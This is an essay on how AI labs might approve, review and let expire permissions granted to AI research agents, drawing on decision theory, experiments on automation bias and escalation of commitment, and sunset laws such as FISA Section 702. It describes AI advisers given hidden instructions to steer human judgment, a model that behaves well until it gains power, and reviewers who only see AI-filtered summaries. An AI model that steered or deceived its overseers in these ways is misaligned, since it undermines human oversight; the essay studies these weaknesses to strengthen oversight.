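*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a project should stop at each threshold on a list until its technical teams can make a robust case for safety. If they fail because the science is not ready, the project still stops. It also concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than today's. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore block every such model, including the safe ones.

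That could be a serious loss. If two of 100 proposals are harmful and nobody can tell which, approving them all gains 98 and loses 38 at the stakes used above, so a lab that refused them all would give up a net 60. If ten were harmful, approving them all would gain 90 and lose 190, and refusing them all would be right. The objection is therefore strongest for routine expansions that rarely go wrong and whose safety is expensive to prove. Kaplow adds that the cost of applying discourages anyone with little to gain, whether or not the proposal is harmful.

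Rivals also affect the threshold, because refusing may let a less careful competitor get ahead. If that does damage worth C, the threshold rises to (B + C)/(B + L), which is 10% when C is 1 and 25% when C is 4. The argument is valid, but C is at least as hard to estimate as p, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of C too.

A lab can answer much of the objection by requiring proof only where the possible loss is large, so agents that tidy documentation wouldn't need a safety case. It can also start with a small trial. Suppose the invented lab gives its agents 500 GPU-hours a week on an isolated cluster instead of the full 10,000, and that this cuts the benefit to 0.05 and the possible loss to 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.05/0.25, or 20%, so a proposal with a 10% risk passes as a trial even though it would fail the 5% threshold for a full grant. The trial has to isolate the agents as well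 as shrink the budget, because cutting benefit and loss in the same proportion would leave the threshold at 5%.

Medicine has a similar middle course, which is to test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should order a test only when the probability lies between them, because only then could the result change the treatment. By the same logic, a provisional grant is worthwhile only if the trial could reveal the danger and the lab would refuse the full grant after a bad result. A model that behaves well until it has more power would pass the trial, and a lab that has come to depend on the trial may find it hard to stop.

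### Who decides when someone else has the information

The approval rule assumes that the approver has an estimate of p. In practice, that estimate may come from the people who want the permission, or from the agents themselves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss with formal authority and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which of several projects is best. The boss chooses if he or she learns enough, but if only the subordinate does, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because picking another project without that knowledge would probably turn out worse.

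Suppose the boss learns enough to choose a project in 20% of cases and the subordinate does in 90%. The boss then makes the choice 20% of the time and signs off on the subordinate's choice 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to start anything.

In this model, the boss weighs the effort of checking against how much checking could improve the outcome. That gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and as their interests move closer together. Suppose the subordinate's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the boss as the best one. The boss then gains 60% of the best project's value by becoming informed if the subordinate knows the answer half the time, but 24% if the subordinate knows it 95% of the time. So as AI agents improve, even diligent, honest approvers have good reason to check less.

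Overload has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its bosses have slightly too much to supervise, because subordinates work harder on proposals that nobody is likely to overrule. A lab that wants productive teams may therefore overload its approvers without meaning to weaken oversight. Having to ask permission can also make people less open, because a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information that would help the boss investigate.

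The basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the boss, which leaves out the danger that matters most here. If a project could cause a loss of 19, an uninformed approver should refuse it. Aghion and Tirole consider a version of this in a footnote. If some projects are harmful, an uninformed boss can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies information that rules those out. This in effect puts the burden of proof on the subordinate and gives formal authority some force even when the boss knows little.

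It works only if the boss can verify the information. A raw log or an experiment that staff can rerun would count, but a summary that the agents wrote themselves would not. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the people who review agent transcripts at Anthropic generally see them after AI systems have filtered and summarised them.

Aghion and Tirole also analyse approval after the fact, where the subordinate starts work without permission and the boss can stop it later, but only at some loss. The boss then intervenes only when letting the work continue would do more harm than stopping it. If stopping a lab's agents would do 3 units of harm and leaving their permission in place would do 2, even an honest reviewer will leave it in place.

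### What faster agents do to the cost of review

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people spend a share h of the original time on review and everything else runs s times faster, the total speed-up is 1/(h + (1 − h)/s). Take a project that used to need 100 hours, five of them for human review:

| Speed of everything except review | Other work, hours | Review, hours | Total, hours | Total speed-up | Further speed-up from dropping review |
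|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 | 5 | 24 | 4.2 | 1.3 times |
| 20 times | 4.75 | 5 | 9.75 | 10.3 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 6.3 times |

The review takes five hours throughout, so its share of the project's time rises from 5% to 84% as the agents get faster. While the review stays, the project can never run more than 20 times faster, however fast the agents become. Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition makes this delay hardest to accept when companies expect an early lead to last.

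The table overstates the pressure when other steps are also slow. If 20 of the 100 hours are a training run that nobody can speed up, and agents do the other 75 hours of work 100 times faster, the project takes 25.75 hours with its 5 hours of review and 20.75 without. Dropping the review then makes the project only 1.24 times faster. People can also review one project while agents work on another. A checkpoint on each expansion of autonomy should take much less time overall than a review of each experiment, because expansions are rarer, which is one of the better arguments for putting scarce human attention there.

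Urgency can make a review less thorough, as well as more tempting to skip. In another part of their model, Aghion and Tirole let the boss decide how long to investigate while a product waits to go on sale. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the shorter the investigation and the more likely the boss is to approve without learning anything. If the subordinate is trustworthy enough, the boss doesn't check at all. They compare this with outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished and then have little choice but to accept it. A lab's reviewers could avoid this by collecting evidence throughout a permission's term.

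### Repeated reviews

Reviewing a permission several times gives people several chances to catch a mistake. If each review catches a bad permission with probability q, independently of the others, the permission survives n reviews with probability (1 − q)^n. If the reviews are cursory and q is 0.05, a bad permission has a 60% chance of surviving ten of them. If the reviews are better and q is 0.3, the chance is under 3%. About seven cursory reviews are as likely to catch a bad permission as one better review.

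A lab may have to choose between frequent reviews and thorough ones. Monthly reviews that each catch 5% of bad permissions take 20 months on average to end one, while quarterly reviews that each catch 30% take ten. Holding reviews more often could therefore weaken protection if it makes them hastier.

Assuming that reviews are independent is optimistic, because the same people may look at the same monitoring data every quarter. Suppose 40% of bad permissions involve a problem that this data cannot reveal, and each review catches half of the rest. The first review still catches 30% of all bad permissions, but after ten reviews 40% remain instead of 3%. More reviews would barely lower that figure, so new evidence or a different reviewer would help more.

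Mistakenly ending good permissions is an error that accumulates too. If each review does this 5% of the time, about 40% of good permissions will have ended after ten reviews. Teams can apply again, which makes these errors less harmful, but they are still a drawback of making permissions expire.

### How far agents change between reviews

These calculations assume that a permission stays either good or bad, but the agents that use it keep improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight AI research problems and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent for every model ran the experiments on a single chip. A model's efficiency was measured by how much computing time it needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months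 since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

At that rate, efficiency grows sixteenfold in a year. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months:

| Time between reviews | Growth in efficiency | Growth in quality of final results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
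| 6 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 1.8 times |

The efficiency column is more relevant to a compute budget. If the invented lab kept upgrading its agents, then after a year its 10,000 GPU-hours a week could do roughly as much as 160,000 would have done at the start. Its GPU-hours would not have increased, so a checkpoint would have no increase to detect. The comparison is loose because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another, and a large cluster runs many at once.

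The sixteenfold figure is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies growth of anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold in a year. The tasks had clear, quick scores, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models. Efficiency also doesn't measure danger, since agents could become much better at choosing experiments without becoming more likely to cause harm.

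Still, a yearly review looks too slow if the approvers' evidence is about what the agents can do. A lab that wants efficiency to no more than double between reviews needs one every three months. If reviewers spend six weeks preparing their evidence, the agents could be 1.4 times as efficient by the time anyone signs. Progress also comes in jumps when a new model replaces an old one, which may happen the day after a renewal. The invented lab could deal with this by making its 90-day permission lapse early whenever a more capable model takes over the work.

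## Experiments on approving, stopping and renewing

A review can catch a bad permission only if the reviewer judges it independently. At AI companies, reviewers increasingly work alongside AI agents that may already favour one answer.

### Judgment calls made with an agent

The experiment closest to this situation comes from Anthropic. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced, each with two defensible options:

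| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity | Changes in productivity over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

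For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had an assigned side.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore chosen about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If the four decisions were independent, analysts would choose the agent's option on all four in 55% of analyses, compared with 6% by chance.

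The experiment compared people whose agents leaned in opposite directions, and no group worked with a neutral agent. This measures well how much the agents swayed people, but it doesn't show what the analysts would have chosen without that influence. Agents aren't neutral in ordinary use either. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. Several reviewers who used the same model could therefore agree without having judged independently.

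Taking the agent away would also have drawbacks. The Chinese technology outlet ITHome reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analyses done without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes instead of 65.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned side shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the sides it had taken on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this prediction analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

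If the pattern holds, a checkpoint may put human approval at the wrong step. In a sunset review of the invented lab's compute budget, somebody has to decide whether to count bad experiments or the GPU-hours they used, and whether to average over all teams or look at the heaviest users. An agent making choices like these could decide the renewal before the two heads see a recommendation. Checking for errors wouldn't help, because either option is defensible. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect misalignment to be harder to catch in high-level decisions than in narrow operational tasks.

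More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest. A written justification, which many approval procedures require, is therefore poor evidence that the signer thought independently. Some analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than rubber-stamping the recommendation, and the experiment can't distinguish them from those who simply went along.

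### What might make people judge for themselves

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, but they did not test any remedy. Some indirect evidence supports asking first. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. Analysts who had already taken the opposite side kept to it 40% of the time, while only 14% of all choices went against the agent. But people who commit early probably have stronger views to begin with, and these analysts still switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence.

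The study also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional experience. A safety officer judging a lab after years of working there might resist better. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

Showing people alternative analyses seems to help, but they then have to decide what to make of differing results. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested an interface that displays other ways an agent could have done an analysis. Without prompting, participants rarely thought of specific alternatives, and two thirds preferred the new interface. When they saw several results, some became less certain, some settled on the middle one, some looked for the single correct analysis, and one chose the result that best matched their existing beliefs. A lab that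 showed its approvers several analyses would need to decide beforehand what to do if the results conflict.

Another option is to slow down and check more of the agent's work. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an agent on a real company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The study was small and did not randomly assign how much people delegated, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a company that rates reviewers by how much they finish will penalise those who check carefully.

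### When the advice is wrong

Both options in Anthropic's experiment were defensible, so it can't show whether people notice bad advice. Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues tested that in an experiment published in September 2026 and described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Some participants got a neutral adviser, and others got one of two advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option.

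The misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios this shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% of participants called one of these advisers helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The participants were members of the public making low-stakes choices, so the results are weak evidence about how a safety committee would behave. It is more worrying that people could be misled without noticing, because a lab might well ask its staff whether an agent has been useful before renewing its permissions.

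In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested experts on a task that usually has a right answer. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong, a method that a lab could also use to test its own approvers.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
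|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists correctly judged fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be with a good screening system, and the radiologists were working outside their normal clinical routine. In practice, rarer errors might do less total damage but also give radiologists less reason to stay alert.

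An older study suggests that software assistance can make even the most skilled mammogram readers worse. Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it, and Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) put the drop at 14.5 percentage points. The other 44 got slightly better at spotting easy cancers. Six people is a very small sample, but a lab would want similarly skilled people making its final decisions.

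Telling approvers to be careful is easy but seems to do little. Requarth describes a 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. In another study, people who knew more about AI were more confident in the answers they produced with ChatGPT but worse at judging how well they had done.

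### Staying with a failing project

Renewal differs from approval because the reviewers have usually seen the permission granted and often granted it themselves. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) is the classic experiment on how this affects people. In it, 240 business students played company executives. Either the student or somebody else first chose one of the company's two divisions to receive research money. The student then learned how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave a division that had done badly about $13 million of the new money if they had chosen it themselves, and about $9.4 million if somebody else had.

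Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Staw's result doesn't prove that the students made a mistake, since a struggling division might need more money. Later experimenters dealt with this by telling participants what continuing and stopping were each worth, so that stopping was clearly the better choice.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior managers to decide whether to continue or stop a failing new product. Between 45% and 100% of the managers chose to continue, depending on the experimental condition. All 20 academic experts who were given the financial information chose to stop.

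*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) used a similar case to find out why people continue. The 142 participants, mostly MBA students, considered a $2.5 million investment in a new valve for trucks. One group decided whether to launch the valve, with a promotion likely if it succeeded. The other group gave anonymous opinions and left the launch decision to the boss. Two years later in the story, the product had a production fault that nobody could correct, and selling the equipment would bring in more than carrying on. Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch or seemed likely to, 52% chose to continue.

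The researchers concluded that the main cause was people's early optimism rather than their responsibility for the launch. People who had merely formed a good opinion of the valve also read the bad news too favourably. The original analysis gave market share a weight of 70% and market growth only 8%, but participants tended to shift weight to whatever had gone better than they expected. A sunset review could go wrong in the same way if reviewers decided what matters after seeing the results.

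Responsibility may still matter more than they conclude. After accounting for people's beliefs about the product, they found no significant effect of having made the launch decision (p = 0.12). But their estimate implies that people who had made that decision had about 2.2 times the odds of continuing, close to the 2.3 times they found without accounting for beliefs. The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. It is safer to assume that having granted a permission and having liked it from the start both make it harder to end.

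Stage-by-stage reviews don't solve this by themselves. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), Schmidt and Calantone had managers make a go/no-go decision at each stage of a hypothetical project. The managers were more committed to an innovative product than to an ordinary one, even when it was failing. In Schmidt and Calantone's second experiment, published in 2002, managers who had started a project were slower to see that it was failing, and more willing to keep funding it, than managers who had taken it over. Research automation is new and exciting, and the people who review it have often championed it, so both findings are reasons not to rely on the original approvers.

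### Which remedies worked

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways to help managers stop. Better information did not greatly reduce the bias toward continuing. Asking managers at launch to write their own stopping rule did not either, partly because some managers ignored their rule when the time came. The most effective remedies were a stopping rule that somebody else had set in advance and a new person to make the decision.

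This distinction matters for expiring permissions because a team that applies for one will often offer its own conditions, such as stopping if the agents waste too much compute. On this evidence, such a promise is worth little unless somebody else enforces it. The invented lab's scheduling software could enforce it by blocking new experiments once the agents had crossed the limit.

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to reduce escalation in an experiment with students who were marketing a beer. Setting minimum targets in advance, making failure less threatening, and judging people on how they reached their decision instead of how it turned out all worked. The last two suggest that a lab should make it easy for approvers to admit that granting a permission was a mistake, because they will end fewer permissions if doing so damages their careers.

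Evidence for changing the decision-maker also comes from real bank lending. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that moved troubled loans to new staff or monitored them more closely. This reduced escalation but did not eliminate it, and it made lenders more reluctant to classify a borrower as high-risk, because they could lose the account. A lab could create the same incentive by replacing an approver only after someone reports a problem, so it would be better to rotate approvers on a schedule.

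A new approver also needs to be someone who did not hear the original arguments. In the valve experiment, people who had only given an opinion on the launch could still misread the later evidence. A safety head who heard the original proposal but let a colleague sign it is therefore only a partial replacement for that colleague. An outsider avoids this problem but knows less about the work, and so may have formal authority but little real authority.

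Standards can also drift when reviews are repeated. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 57 researchers rate the same idea more than once, and their ratings rose by 0.61 points on a 0-to-10 scale. With that much drift, a proposal that scored 6.6 against a pass mark of 7 could pass a second review without any improvement. Rating research ideas is not the same as judging safety, but a lab could guard against drift with little effort by having reviewers score an old, settled case alongside each renewal.

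### Defaults and accountability

Defaults strongly affect what people choose. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If people would otherwise split evenly, that is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% choosing the option.

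The effect varied a lot between studies. It was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, or when it felt like what they already had. For a first grant, both of these favour a default-off rule, because the agents aren't running and the rule suggests that somebody thinks they shouldn't be. At renewal they may work against it. Although the permission is due to end, the agents have been running for 90 days, so stopping them feels like the change. A renewal form with the old terms already filled in may also look like a recommendation to renew.

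Most of these studies also concern individuals making choices for themselves, such as about retirement savings or organ donation, and defaults work partly because people don't bother to change them. But an engineering team that wants its agents turned back on will make the effort to ask. A default-off rule requires that request, but the approver still has to be willing to refuse it.

In a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, and more about how people reached their answer than which answer they gave. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it. If they learn they are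 accountable only after committing themselves, they put their effort into defending what they did.

An approver at an AI company is often in the less helpful position, because he or she usually knows that the chief executive wants the agents running and, at renewal, has already signed once. Biyalogorsky and colleagues asked 44 students to explain whether the valve company should launch. Those responsible for the decision gave more arguments for their own choice and fewer against it, but they also weighed advantages against disadvantages more explicitly. Naming the person responsible for an approval may therefore lead to better arguments for approving. The research better supports review by an outsider who asks how the approver decided and has no known preference about the result than review by a superior who asks why the project is late.

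### From the laboratory to a company board

An experiment can hold the evidence constant and change one thing, such as who made the first decision. If people then decide differently, something other than the evidence is affecting them, and a company's procedures can take account of it. But these experiments don't show that a board would follow its agents 86% of the time. The participants mostly decided alone, within an hour or so, about fictional companies. Directors have weeks, advisers and colleagues who can object, and they may lose billions if they are wrong.

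Higher stakes don't reliably remove the problem. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after accounting for their performance. The bank's lenders were professionals handling real loans. Boards might do better because directors can challenge one another, or worse because they all want the same outcome. We can't tell which from experiments on individuals.

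The experiments also don't reproduce the pressure from competitors. A director who expects a rival to gain from any delay may renew a permission even if they understand the risk, and better procedures for reducing bias wouldn't remove that reason.

Subject to those limits, the experiments support some versions of the three devices more than others. For the invented lab's compute budget, someone outside the team would write and weight the renewal criteria before the agents began. After 90 days, a person who had no part in the original grant would apply those criteria to the raw records and write down a provisional answer before seeing what the agents recommend, though writing the answer down first has the least direct evidence. A one-off checkpoint has less support because it doesn't reopen the original decision. An expiry date does reopen it, but if the same two heads renew the budget using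 criteria they choose that morning, they will be deciding under much the same conditions as the managers who kept a failing product on the market.

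## The record of laws with expiry dates

Legislators who renew an expiring law are in much the same position as the two heads of the invented lab. They or their predecessors granted the power, people now rely on it, and somebody will blame them if ending it goes badly. Unlike most participants in the experiments, they also have staff, organised opponents and years to prepare. Some expiry dates have prompted serious reform, while others are extended each year as a formality.

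### The arguments for and against temporary laws

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that temporary laws suit problems that lawmakers do not yet understand well, such as a newly discovered danger. Lawmakers can act at once and decide again when they know more. An end date also shifts bargaining power. In the United States, a permanent law normally stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president agree to end it, whereas a temporary law ends unless all three agree to keep it. Whichever of them likes the temporary law least can therefore demand changes in return for renewing it.

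Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also argues that an expiry date invites lobbying each time it approaches, because the people who benefit from the law have to defend it again and legislators can expect attention and donations from them. For example, Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her case is compelling for taxes but that she applies it too broadly.

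A lab's compute budget may resemble the tax credit. The teams that want renewal are organised and know the date, while most of the people who would bear the risk are outside the company and don't know about the decision.

### Sunset reviews in the American states

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. These laws give government boards and agencies expiry dates, typically four to twelve years apart, with a review before each. A 1990 survey by Kearney found that 12 of the 36 states had already repealed or suspended their sunset laws (summarised in Daniels 1994, *Termination, Innovation and the American States*). By then, states had used these laws to end more than 325 bodies, but this did not always reduce the size of government. Florida, for example, had ended 90 agencies and created 104.

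Most of the states that gave up had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few staff for the reviews. Earlier research had found that legislatures with low professionalism were also among the most likely to adopt sunset laws. So the legislatures that most wanted help supervising agencies were often the least able to use it. A lab whose managers can't keep up with their AI agents might want expiring permissions for the same reason, but lack the people to review them.

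The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than they saved. It also cites a 2001 survey in which 16 of the 32 states that had tried sunset reviews had abandoned them. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a study from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, legislators "simply rubber-stamped" the extension of most early sunset legislation.

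Later figures are more mixed. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 (21%) of the boards or laws under review. But Ohio accounted for 79 of those, many of them small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%. Alaska and Connecticut renewed all 29 they reviewed.

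Counting only closures understates the effect of sunset reviews, because a legislature can also renew a body or law with changes. In what Baugus and Bose call a nonscientific sample of 15 sunset reports, legislatures renewed 12 bodies or laws, seven of them with significant changes. Maryland, for instance, closed its independent board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because there were too few of them to pay for it. The state moved the board's work to a committee under its nursing board. For a lab, too, the most useful result of a review may often be a narrower or better-monitored permission.

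It is less clear that sunset laws save money overall. Baugus and Bose cite a comparison by Waller that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without them. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports more favourable results from a 2025 analysis with Jones, particularly where the expiry applied to agencies. The size and durability of the gains varied between states. Quandt concludes that the laws work best when legislators might really let something expire and must actively choose to renew it.

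### The Texas commission

Texas has kept its reviews going since 1977 by giving them to a permanent body, the Sunset Advisory Commission. Ten legislators and two members of the public sit on it, and it has its own professional staff. About 130 agencies are subject to review, usually once every 12 years:

1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself, covering its purpose, its results and its problems.
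2. The commission's staff spend several months checking this account. They talk to people inside and outside the agency, then publish a report that recommends whether to keep it and what to change.
3. The commission holds a public hearing on the report.
4. The commissioners vote on the recommendations and send them to the legislature.
5. Legislators consider a bill that renews the agency with changes, which they can amend. If no bill passes, the agency closes, normally after a year to wind up its affairs.
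6. Staff later check whether a surviving agency has made the changes.

The experiments on failing projects support several features of this procedure. People with no stake in the agency gather the evidence, and they publish their recommendations before the politicians commit themselves. Between 2006 and 2013, Texas ended 14 of the 79 bodies it reviewed, by Baugus and Bose's count. Since 1977 it has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more.

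Reforms far outnumber closures. In its latest round, the commission proposed 100 changes to the law and 106 instructions to agency managers, with estimated net savings of $135 million over five years, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The centre puts the return since 1985 at $17 for every dollar spent. An earlier Nevada study put it at $27 for the 27 years to 2009. Both figures depend on estimates of what the state would otherwise have spent, which nobody can observe.

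An agency that needs a bill to survive has a strong reason to accept reforms, but politicians can use the same bill to get something unrelated. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas refused to advance a bill renewing the state's medical board unless the House acted on his other priorities, including a bill on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. Two years later legislators could not agree on a bill for the plumbing board, and the governor kept it open under disaster powers, citing unfinished repairs from Hurricane Harvey. Few people in either dispute thought Texas should stop licensing doctors or plumbers, so the threat of expiry was mostly a bargaining tool.

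### Surveillance powers after 2001

Security powers are a harder test, because a legislator who lets one lapse risks the blame for the next attack. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave new expiry dates to the other two, including Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records through a secret court.

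The government had begun using Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public and many legislators did not know this when Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed it in 2013. At the next expiry, in June 2015, Congress let the section lapse for a day and then renewed it in a form that ended the bulk collection. The 2015 deadline changed the programme, as the earlier ones had not, because legislators now knew what they were renewing and because a federal appeals court had just ruled that the law had never authorised the collection.

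Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not agree on a replacement. Each chamber passed a renewal with reforms, but the texts differed. The president threatened a veto, Republican support fell, and House leaders withdrew the bill. Both chambers had voted to keep the power, so it is hard to call the lapse a considered decision to end it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The collection includes Americans' communications with those targets, and the FBI can search it for information about Americans without a warrant. Congress has set an end date each time it renewed the section and has used most renewals to change it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming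 Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Deadline | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| December 2017 | Passed a short extension, then renewed it for six years | Some limits on FBI searches in ordinary criminal cases |
| December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the yearly defence bill | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | More checks on FBI searches, but more companies obliged to assist |
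| April 2026 | Extended it twice, to 30 April and then 12 June | None |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse | Existing court approval remains valid until March 2027 |

The 2024 renewal was contested. Two House committees had produced rival bills the previous autumn, and an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in a 212–212 tie. Congress instead required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer for most such searches and to write down their reasons. Staff also had to opt in to include Section 702 data in a search, which made access to the data default-off.

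FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The expiry date doesn't explain the whole fall, because the FBI had tightened its own procedures before Congress wrote them into law. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI does not track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. Reopening a permission also gives its supporters a chance to expand it, and Goitein objected that the 2024 law widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

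### The lapse of June 2026

In April 2026, five-year and 18-month FISA renewals both failed in the House, and Congress passed a stopgap of less than two weeks, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal with new penalties for abuse, by 235 to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate did not adopt it, and Congress passed a second stopgap that ran to 12 June.

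By early June, a three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible. It collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the power while Pulte was the pick. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. The extension needed a two-thirds majority under the fast-track procedure that leaders had chosen, according to *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

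The quarrel over Pulte was partly about the merits, since a change in who controls a surveillance power is a good reason to reconsider it. But the quarrel blocked agreement on the rules themselves, and many who voted no wanted the power restored once the appointment was settled.

The lapse also stopped very little. A court approves the programme for a year at a time and had done so in March, a month before the April deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the law's transition rules allow collection under an existing approval to continue until that approval expires. That gave the agencies about nine more months. Such a rule avoids a sudden gap, but it weakens the deadline because legislators can miss it without immediate consequences. The invented lab would have the same problem if agents could start a six-month experiment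 on the last day of a 90-day budget.

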